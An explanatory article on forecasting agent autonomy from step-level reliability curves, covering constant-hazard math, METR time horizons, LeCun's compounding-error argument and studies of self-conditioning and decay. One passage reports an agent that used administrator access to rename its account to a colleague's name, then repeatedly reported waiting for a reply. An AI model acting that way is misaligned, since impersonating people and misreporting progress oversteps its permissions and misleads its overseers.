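# Forecasting when AI agents can work autonomously: step-level reliability curves and time horizons

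## What is a step-level reliability curve, and why might it forecast autonomy?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking repeated actions, such as running code or calling tools, and reading the results. A person can check a chatbot's answer before using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an agent's failures can do more harm because it acts directly. How long an agent can work before someone has to check on it therefore matters to companies deciding which jobs to hand over, and to people who study AI risk and want to know what an agent could complete unsupervised.

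One way to forecast autonomy is to track the length of the whole tasks that agents complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which a fitted curve puts an agent's chance of success at a stated level, such as 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures how demanding a task is, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* against reading it as the number of hours an agent can run by itself.

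A step-level reliability curve plots an agent's per-step success rate, or the task success it implies, against the number of steps in a task. Small error rates matter in long tasks: an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will still fail most 100-step tasks if any single mistake ruins the whole task. If such curves are regular enough, researchers might be able to use measurements on tasks of modest length to predict how agents will perform on longer tasks that nobody has yet had the time or money to test.

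### A repair in a hundred steps

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a software repository, and the fix takes 100 tool calls, such as searching for files, opening them, editing code and running the tests. A step is one unit of the agent's work, here a single tool call. The per-step success rate, p, is the probability that the agent does a step correctly. End-to-end success means that the bug is gone and the tests pass when the agent stops, even if it made mistakes along the way.

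The depth of a task is the number of dependent steps it requires, in this case 100. Independent steps don't add depth. METR, for example, counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A hundred unrelated spelling corrections in the repository would be shallow for the same reason. The repair is deep because the right edit depends on having found the right file, and the next edit depends on what the tests showed after the last one.

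The hazard rate, a term from survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last before they fail), is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. Suppose 1,000 copies of the agent start the repair, 900 are still on course after 40 calls, and 9 of those 900 go wrong on call 41. The hazard at call 41 is then 1%. The other 100 runs have already failed, so any further mistakes they make don't count.

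Once the hazard at every step is known, the chance of getting through the whole chain follows by multiplication. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it in this form, with λ₁ for the hazard at step 1, λ₂ for the hazard at step 2, and so on:

S(n) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

This is exact for any agent if "failure" means something the run cannot recover from. But it is not much use for forecasting, because it requires a separate number for every step, including steps later in a run than anyone has measured.

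### The constant-hazard model

The simplest way out is to suppose that the hazard never changes. Each step then succeeds with the same probability p, and the product collapses to

S(n) = pⁿ

To find the depth at which success has fallen to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives n ln(p) = ln(s), and so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for language models and calls the result the horizon length. When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −e, so the depth at 50% success is roughly 0.69/e.

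An agent with 99% success per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and it completes the 100-call repair 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the 50% point rises to about 693 steps, and the repair succeeds 90% of the time. If users need 99% end-to-end success, however, they can leave this agent alone for only about 10 steps. Completing the 100-call repair with 99% reliability requires a per-step success rate of 99.99%, or one error in ten thousand calls.

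| Success per step | Depth at 50% success | Depth at 80% success | Depth at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies every depth by ten. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% divides the depth by about 69, whatever the agent's error rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, finds the same ratio when tasks are measured in human working time instead of steps. Under a constant hazard, the 99% time horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

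Sinha and colleagues argue that because errors compound, small gains in per-step success can greatly increase the depth an agent reaches, though people usually present compounding as bad news. Suppose per-step success rises from 98.9% to 99.5% and then to 99.7%. The gains are about half a percentage point and then about a quarter, which would look like levelling off on a benchmark of single steps. Yet the depth at 50% success doubles each time, from 64 to 128 to 256 steps. Under this model, steady doubling of depth requires ever smaller gains per step.

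This model appeals to forecasters because it describes an agent with one number, the hazard. If the hazard halves on a regular schedule, the depth at every success rate doubles on the same schedule, including success rates too high to test on long tasks.

### LeCun's argument

The formula is much older than language models, but it entered this debate mostly through the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, who used it to argue that language models were a dead end. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and add each new token to the input used to produce the next. In posts preserved on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun lets e be the probability that any given token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He argues that training can reduce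 e but cannot eliminate the problem, which only a non-autoregressive model would solve.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a May 2026 post on a Stanford site, Miranda traces the best-known statement of this argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun. Sinha and colleagues cite slides from a March 2023 debate at New York University, including one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". As with steps, the chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and about every 700 at 0.1%.

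The formula rested on an argument that errors should be fatal. The post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* reproduces a sympathetic summary of it. A model learns from text that people wrote, but as it generates, it reads more and more of its own output. In a chess commentary, it may write that the queen has been captured when it is still on the board. Published chess analysis seldom contains that sort of blunder, so the model is now continuing a kind of text it never learned from, and its next moves get worse. This is a reason to think that errors do not get repaired, but also a reason to doubt that e stays constant, because the error rate should be higher once the text contains an error.

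The summary treats it as a weakness that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", only doubles the length of coherent text. Sinha and colleagues get their optimistic result from the same arithmetic. The two readings differ on how hard it is to halve an error rate, which can't be determined from the formula.

The argument has since been extended from tokens to agents' actions. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, finds no model with a per-step success rate of exactly 1 on any non-trivial task and concludes that collapse after enough steps is a mathematical certainty, though this follows only if the argument's assumptions hold.

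### What the formula takes for granted

Miranda considers the algebra beyond dispute but thinks the error model needs testing. The post lists three assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Wang and colleagues make a fourth assumption explicit, that all N steps in the formula are necessary. An agent can violate any of these assumptions, and the effect on a forecast depends on which one it violates.

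The formula pⁿ assumes a constant error rate, but the calls in a repair vary in difficulty. Listing a directory is trivial, while deciding which function is to blame may be most of the job. If 99 calls each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds half the time, the average per-step rate is 99.4%. Treating that average as constant predicts 55% success over 100 calls, when the true figure is 45%. A rate that drifts along the chain distorts the forecast more. An agent with 99.9% success on each of its first 50 calls would be expected to complete 100 calls 90% of the time, but if its rate slips to 99% for the other 50, it will succeed only about 58% of the time. The error rate among runs that have not yet failed could also fall as the agent proceeds, perhaps because those are the runs in which it understood the bug. Then pⁿ underestimates success on long tasks, and if the error rate fell fast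 enough, success would level off above zero instead of collapsing as Mittal predicts.

An average per-step success rate doesn't show whether errors are independent. Imagine 1,000 runs of the 100-call repair at 99% per step, which makes about 1,000 errors in 100,000 calls. If the errors are scattered at random, they spoil 63% of the runs. If they cluster ten to a run, they spoil 100 runs and leave 90% flawless. If they fall exactly one to a run, no run is flawless. Clustering is probably the usual case, as Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) remark in *Beyond pass@1* that a confused agent tends to stay confused. There is also evidence of dependence between single tokens. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) describes models that got the last digit of a product wrong when they generated the whole number, but did better on that digit when the researchers supplied the correct digits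 before it.

Runs of the same task can also share a cause of success or failure. METR reports that on tasks taking a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. The agent's 50% time horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes. If it had the same independent chance of success at every step, it would have mixed results on nearly all of these tasks. The 50% here mostly reflects which task the agent got, so rerunning a failed task will often produce another failure.

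Dependence between steps also complicates measurement. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of steps that update the state correctly, whether or not the state was right beforehand. This definition is sensible for studying how models carry out a plan, but it includes steps taken after a mistake. If one mistake makes others more likely, those steps lower the average, even though they can't affect the outcome of a task where the first error is fatal. Using that average as p in pⁿ therefore makes the forecast for such a task too low. The correct value for p is one minus the hazard, which counts only steps taken before any mistake has occurred.

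The calculation also assumes that every step is necessary, but an agent looking for a bug can open an irrelevant file or run a bad search and lose only a few seconds. If only 40 of the 100 calls have to be right, the exponent should be 40, and an agent at 99% per step succeeds 67% of the time instead of 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar correction for text, sorting tokens by how much of the later text depends on them.

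The formula's most obvious omission is that agents can recover from mistakes. A programmer who breaks something can run the tests, see the failure and fix it, and so can an agent with a test suite. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten, the error rate that compounds is 0.1%. A commenter on *Contra LeCun* thought this settled the matter, because models that reason in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with a right one, so the probability of error does not always rise as the text gets longer. That refutes the claim that errors must accumulate, but it doesn't show how often agents notice and correct their mistakes.

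Real success rates can therefore be higher or lower than pⁿ. Unnecessary steps and recovery from errors raise them, while a changing hazard or dependent errors can move them in either direction. LeCun seems to have accepted part of this. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption. The formula is best treated as a baseline. Wang and colleagues and Ord both use it this way, calculating the success rate expected under a constant hazard and then looking for where agents depart from it.

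### What counts as a step?

So far, a step has meant a tool call, but a task can be divided in other ways. Suppose the agent completes the repair half the time. If the repair takes 100 tool calls, the success rate per call is 99.3%. If a manager divides the same job into 10 subtasks (reproduce the bug, locate it, write the fix and so on), the rate per subtask is 93.3%. If the agent generates 50,000 tokens along the way, the rate per token is 99.9986%. All three rates describe the same agent with the same record, so a per-step rate can't be interpreted without knowing what counts as a step.

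If the hazard is constant, the choice of step size does not matter within a single task. Ten steps that each succeed 99.3% of the time have about a 93% chance of all succeeding, the same as one step ten times as long. Ord makes the same point about human time. The chance of success depends only on the task's total length, so an hour-long task is equally likely to succeed whether it is one piece, six ten-minute pieces, or one twenty-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces.

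Comparing tasks, or extrapolating from short tasks to long ones, is difficult because the forecast depends on what "twice as deep" means. Khanal and colleagues built a benchmark of 396 tasks, ranging from under five minutes to two hours or more, and divided each into three to six subtasks. The longest tasks therefore have hardly more subtasks than the shortest, but each subtask is bigger. An agent with 50% end-to-end success would have a per-subtask success rate between 79% and 89%, and that figure would not help predict its performance on a task ten times as long. The benchmark therefore records human time and the expected number of tool calls separately, after a pilot showed that the two diverged between kinds of work. Its "Reliability Decay Curve" is related to the step-level curve, but it shows how the chance that several repeated attempts all succeed changes with human duration.

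Human minutes are an uneven unit of difficulty, which weakens their appeal as a universal step even though every task can be measured in them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the length by ten.

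Treating tool calls or turns as steps also causes problems, because the success rate can depend heavily on which ones count as errors. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a repository was, then copy it and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The 22-minute run contains 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the agent. If those two are the only errors, the per-step success rate is about 98%. If every turn of pointless waiting is also an error, it is about 15%. Both ways of scoring this failed run are defensible.

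The example also shows why depth has to mean the steps a task *requires*. Wang and colleagues point out that failed attempts can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. A curve that plotted success against the steps an agent actually took would put the worst runs at the greatest depths, so success would fall with depth partly because failures add steps. Researchers can avoid this with artificial tasks, where they set the number of steps in advance. Real repairs may have several correct routes of different lengths, so their required depth is at best an estimate.

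### The case for forecasting from steps

Measuring whole tasks instead is difficult, mainly because long ones are scarce and expensive. METR needs a human completion time for every task, usually from paid experts. When it measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark, and adds that there were few very long tasks and that many of their human times were guesses. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so that limit is out of date. But anyone who measures whole tasks has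 to keep building ones longer than the best agents can manage.

Time horizons are even harder to measure at high reliability. METR does not report a 99% time horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Step-level tests are easier to produce in bulk. A program can generate chains of any depth along with the right answer at every step, so nobody has to time experts or judge the answers.

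Scoring individual steps does not by itself provide more evidence than scoring whole runs. In 100 runs of the repair, an agent at 99.9% reliability per step makes about ten errors, and an agent at 99.99% makes about one. If every error is fatal, end-to-end results separate the two agents equally well, with ten failed runs against one. The savings come from using cheaper tasks and from getting more information out of failed runs. When an agent fails nearly every attempt at a long task, its end-to-end score stays near zero even as the agent improves, but the step record still shows how far each run got.

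Measuring individual steps may also expose failures that matter only in longer tasks. An agent that is 99.9% reliable per step completes a ten-step task 99% of the time, so few people would notice anything wrong with it. In Mittal's experiments, models had to follow a hidden chain by calling an inspection tool, with each link revealing only the next. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8, and 13% at 16. A test that stopped at 4 steps would have found no failures, and applying the constant-hazard formula to the 8-step result would have forecast 76% at 16. The models are old, and every success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only about fifteen runs per entry. Still, the drop from 87% to 13% is too large to be noise, and it is a reason to measure the curve at several depths instead of extrapolating from a single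 value of p.

Step records can also test an assumption behind any forecast from short tasks to long ones, that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps alone. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) tested this by giving the model Qwen3-8B chains of 24 simple arithmetic steps, and chains of 48 steps that began with the same 24. Over 800 runs of each, the model got the first 24 steps right 697 times when they were the whole task and 573 times when more steps followed. Most of the difference seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An end-to-end score would show only that the longer chains failed more often, which errors in the extra steps alone could explain.

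## What happens to accuracy per step when it is measured directly?

An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. A score for the whole task does not separate these causes. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the slips, which they call failures of execution, so they designed a task in which the model receives both the plan and the facts.

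The model gets a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and it starts with a total of zero. Each turn names one or more of the words. The model looks up their numbers, adds them to the total and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, a first turn that names both should end at 57. The task supplies the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to look up numbers and add them. A step here is one lookup and one addition.

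In the first experiment, seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each did 100 runs in which every turn named one word. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% success rate per step would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs. For that to happen by turn 15, the success rate per step has to average about 95.5%.

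Accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues score each update separately, so the decline is not explained by one wrong total making the next one wrong. If a model reports 60 instead of 57 and then adds 10 to get 70, they score the first turn as wrong and the second as right.

The near-perfect first turn is easier than later ones, though, because the total begins at zero, so the model looks up a number but does no real addition. The totals also tend to get larger as a run proceeds. Some of the early drop in accuracy therefore comes from moving from an easy step to ordinary ones. Tests of the separate operations help explain the rest. Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given in the prompt, and faster when they also had to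 look the numbers up. The hard part seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

Some of the errors counted in the experiment were formatting failures rather than arithmetic mistakes. About a tenth of the samples broke the rules for formatting an answer, and Qwen3-8B broke them more often because it wrote its working for the sum in the space reserved for the answer.

### Do models repeat their own mistakes?

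In a normal run, a model has more text to read by turn 100 than it had at turn 1, and more of that text is its own mistakes. To separate these two changes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The amount of text stayed about the same whatever the share of errors.

Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the length of the context (the text the model is given). Adding errors to the record lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the number of errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context. They explain that language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a record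 full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. LeCun's supporters had made a similar argument about models that read their own output, but without an experiment that varied only the errors.

Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, so the length of the text hardly hurt them. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the record rose.

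Thinking made a bigger difference. Thinking models are trained by reinforcement learning (practice with a reward for success) to reason in writing before they answer. The Qwen3 thinking models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may steer models toward the right answer instead of the likeliest continuation. They also note that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so a thinking model starts each turn without it.

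Their summary, "Thinking fixes self-conditioning", is too broad. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports tests of 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task, with failed attempts in the models' context. Performance fell most in small open models, but it also fell in frontier models. Telling a model that the attempt was wrong did not generally stop it from making structurally similar errors. The two results may be compatible. In the running-sum task, the planted mistakes are bare numbers, with no reasoning for the model to copy. An agent's record of a day's programming contains theories about the bug and half-finished code, so it resembles a failed attempt more than a list of wrong totals.

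There is also evidence that models repeat the same error. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after a conversation that contained wrong answers from either the user or the model itself. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices matched one of those earlier answers.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic work by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning appears in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These figures are weak evidence because Sinha and colleagues searched for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent that misread its instructions at the start would do that even if its first mistake did not influence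 its second.

Self-conditioning begins only after an agent makes a mistake, so it shouldn't change a forecast of the chance of a flawless run. That chance depends on accuracy when there are no earlier mistakes, which stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns in the largest models. The study therefore supports the constant-hazard model more than its headline finding of falling accuracy suggests, at least for large models on a simple task. Self-conditioning does harm performance on work where mistakes can be repaired, because the agent becomes less reliable just when it needs to notice and fix a mistake.

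### How far could frontier models get in one turn?

Sinha and colleagues tested the frontier models of 2025 differently. They put many words into a single turn and found the most words for which a model still gave the correct total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, handled more than 100. The right-hand column of the table converts each result into an error rate, assuming a constant hazard.

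| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 steps |

At GPT-5's error rate per addition, an agent would complete the 100-call repair 99% of the time, but tool calls are harder than additions. The additions also don't depend on one another as the repair's steps do. A model can add a list of numbers in any order or in several batches, so a sum of 2,176 numbers is not 2,176 steps deep by the definition used here. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplication, where order matters. Models that answered directly failed again, this time at multiplying even two matrices, and written reasoning again helped a great deal. The frontier results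 also rest on only 20 to 50 runs per model. With 20 runs, a measured rate of 80% could easily be ten points off.

Accuracy also depended on how the steps were grouped into turns. If the hazard per step were constant, 100 turns of one step would be as hard as 10 turns of ten steps. Qwen3-32B did worse when the same number of steps was split into many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did best when each turn had either very few steps or very many. A success rate per step measured with one grouping may be wrong for another, even on the same arithmetic.

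### Is the cause the number of steps or the length of the text?

The hidden-chain experiments described earlier are part of a larger study that measured accuracy per step. It covers 10,664 runs by six open models, with 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, and three commercial models. The models worked on four kinds of generated task at five depths, under three rules about how much of the earlier record they could see. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third.

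Success fell faster with depth when the study limited how much of the record the model could see. On a log-odds scale, the slope was −0.69 with a limited record and −0.44 otherwise. If long text were the cause, showing the model less of it should have slowed the decline. The study concludes that agents get worse because they have taken more steps, regardless of the length of the text.

Sinha and colleagues found the opposite. When Gemma3-12B could see only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and it did better with shorter windows. Differences between the tasks probably explain the disagreement. In a running sum, the latest total contains everything useful from the earlier turns, so cutting them removes only clutter and old mistakes. But if step 12 depends on something the agent learned at step 3, cutting the earlier turns removes information it needs. Limiting the record therefore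 both shortens it and can remove needed information, so an experiment that does both can't rule out length as a cause. In Zhao's test with Qwen3-8B, longer prompts seem to have caused most of the drop in success, which suggests that length does matter.

The fall from 0.58 to 0.44 is also hard to reconcile with the study's main conclusion that success follows a geometric law, which requires each model's per-step rate to stay constant. Here the rate drops by a quarter during a run, and the study itself warns that the hazard accelerates. However, the drop does not prove that agents become less reliable, because one early mistake in a hidden chain can make every later link wrong and so lower the scores of late steps.

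The study also has smaller problems. The money for the tool-using task ran out before the longest chains were complete, so it does not show what happens beyond 16 links. The study also dropped three small models that did not follow its answer format, and all its tasks are synthetic.

### Does success fall faster than a constant rate predicts?

Khanal and colleagues say that it does, based on the largest of these experiments. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model had three attempts at each task under each of two scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop), for a total of 23,392 completed runs. On single attempts under the simpler scaffold, average success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes of human time), 59.8% on medium ones (5 to 30 minutes), 50.5% on long ones (30 minutes to 2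 hours) and 52.1% on very long ones.

The baseline is a constant failure rate per step, with medium tasks assumed to have about twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks about four times as many. A short-task success rate of p would then fall to p² on medium tasks and p⁴ on long ones. Some models did worse than this. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks when the baseline was 33%, and Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of medium tasks when the baseline was 28.6%.

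The same calculation for all ten models gives a different picture.

| Model | Short tasks, observed | Long tasks, predicted (p⁴) | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
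| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Average | 76.3% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. GLM-4.5 Air fell short by about two points, well within the margin of error. Qwen3 30B fell further short, but that result is doubtful because its short-task rate has a margin of error of 8.6 points. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, the prediction would be 20% and the model would have beaten it. Mistral Nemo dropped sharply between short and medium tasks, but then stopped falling and ended above the prediction for long tasks.

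Raising the overall average of 76.3% to the fourth power gives 34%, which makes the decline look much slower than geometric. This exaggerates the gap, because the ten separate predictions average 45.6%. But if very long tasks have eight times as many steps as short ones, the average prediction for them is 29%, and the models achieved 52.1%. The multipliers also favor the claim that decay is faster than geometric, because a long task takes humans at least six times as long as a short one, and a higher exponent would lower the predictions further. The data therefore do not support that claim. They also don't show that the hazard falls within a task, because averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens the curve even if each task has a constant hazard.

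Khanal and colleagues see another sign of compounding errors in runs that ended before the agent completed its first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But the first subtask of a very long task is bigger, so agents would fail it more often even if their errors were independent.

The type of task affected performance more than its length did. The study measures partial credit with a Graceful Degradation Score, the share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance. Between short and very long tasks, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software work, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document work. A pilot suggests that document scores may have held up because those tasks require fewer steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, because people spend much of that time reading, while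 software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25.

The study's Variance Amplification Factor, which compares the variance of results on longer tasks with the variance on shorter ones, is harder to interpret. It was about 2.5 for the best models and below 1 for the worst, and Khanal and colleagues call high values a signature of capability. But most of this pattern follows from the models' success rates. A pass-or-fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.2, close to the measured 2.49.

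The Meltdown Onset Point is meant to detect when an agent starts to behave incoherently. It flags an agent whose last five tool calls are varied enough, which under the study's threshold requires at least four different tools. It flagged DeepSeek V3 in 19% of very long tasks and never flagged most of the weaker models. An agent that searches, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests would meet the threshold. An agent stuck calling one tool repeatedly would not, though the measure is supposed to detect that behaviour too. The best models may therefore "melt down" most often only because they use more of their tools.

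The second scaffold gave agents a scratchpad, which the software inserted into the prompt on every turn. It did not help any of the ten models on long and very long tasks. Kimi K2.5's score fell by 0.14 and Mistral Small 24B's by 0.13, but six models lost 0.03 or less. Khanal and colleagues think that writing and rereading notes used up steps and space in the prompt. These results are a good reason to distrust this scratchpad, but they are weak evidence about better-designed memory.

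The experiment may also have ended some runs that would have succeeded. The software stopped agents that repeated themselves or used more than 120,000 input tokens. It also capped the number of steps, at 50 according to one part of the paper and 70 according to another, and some very long tasks needed an estimated 60. When *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web-browsing tasks, raised its cap from 100 steps to 200 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the share of hard tasks the model completed perfectly rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. Its efficiency score was about the same under both caps, so the model was still doing useful work after step 100. The runs cut off by the lower cap would therefore have looked like decay, even though the model was still making progress.

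The hidden-chain study's forecasts for real workloads also have an averaging problem. The study forecasts 42% success on tasks as long as GAIA's and 24% on production tasks of a hundred steps. Its mean success rate per step is about 0.61, but at that rate an agent would complete only 2% of eight-step tasks, which is roughly the length of a GAIA task. No other constant rate fits both forecasts, because 42% at 8 steps implies 90% per step, while 24% at 100 steps implies 98.6%. The likeliest explanation is that the forecasts average over models and tasks of very different difficulty. If about a quarter of the model-task combinations hardly ever fail, average success will stay near 25% over many steps. The mean of 0.61 must also combine different rates, because an agent with that rate would complete 14% of four-step tasks, and Qwen2.5-72B completed all of its four-step chains. The forecasts may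 not describe any single agent, so they are a poor basis for a company's budget for its own agent.

### Where do the errors fall?

Averages can also mislead within a single task. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested several models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, on two puzzles. They explained the best strategy in the prompt, so the models were given the plan, as in the running-sum task. They then asked for one move at a time, always from the correct position, so an earlier mistake could not affect a later answer.

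In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places, both models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Different models had trouble with different moves, so the difficulty of a move depends partly on the model.

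Suppose a puzzle takes 195 moves, and a model is perfect on 194 of them but wrong 98% of the time on the other. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, which would predict a 37% chance of completing the puzzle, but the real chance is 2%. Asking the model several times and taking a vote doesn't help much on a move it consistently gets wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé also found a kind of self-conditioning in reverse. When they asked GPT-5.2 for eight moves at once and it got the first one right, it tended to stay accurate for the rest. The effect was weaker in o4-mini. Part of the effect may come from easy stretches of the puzzle, where all the moves are likely to be right.

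The same number of steps can also be much harder in some kinds of work than in others. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measure a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it, and lengthen tasks by adding steps. They collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude. The success of agents controlling a robot could drop sharply when a task grew from one action to three, while web-browsing agents had little trouble with three actions. However, some of the longer tasks combine several separate jobs, which adds length without necessarily adding depth.

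No program can check every step of real work against a right answer, so people have to judge. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators read 50 failed runs containing 1,373 steps and marked the steps that were wrong. Their agreement was 0.538 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study counted a step as an error only if all three agreed, which probably makes the agents look more accurate than they were. When annotators disagree this much, nobody could tell 99% accuracy per step from 99.9%, although an agent with 99.9% accuracy can take ten times as many steps, on average, before making an error.

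*Failure as a Process* (2026) does this at a much larger scale, covering 1,794 runs by coding agents and over 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final ones. Wang and colleagues, summarising the results, say the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later. They found the same pattern in their own study of 95 failed runs, where the fault that led to the failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run.

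That pattern may not mean that accuracy improves as a run goes on. Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault that contributed to each failure, which favours early faults. A run can also continue for a long time after it goes wrong, as it did for the agent waiting for Alex Turner, and this makes the fault appear earlier as a fraction of the whole run. Their annotator was also a language model. But if the pattern is real, many long runs fail because of a bad decision near the start, and accuracy at step 100 matters less than synthetic tests suggest.

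### What is known about the frontier models of late 2026?

None of these three main studies includes a frontier model from late 2026. The strongest model in the running-sum study was GPT-5, from August 2025. Khanal and colleagues tested only open models, turned off extended thinking for the two Qwen models, and expected frontier commercial models to do better. No curve of per-step accuracy against depth seems to exist yet for the newest models.

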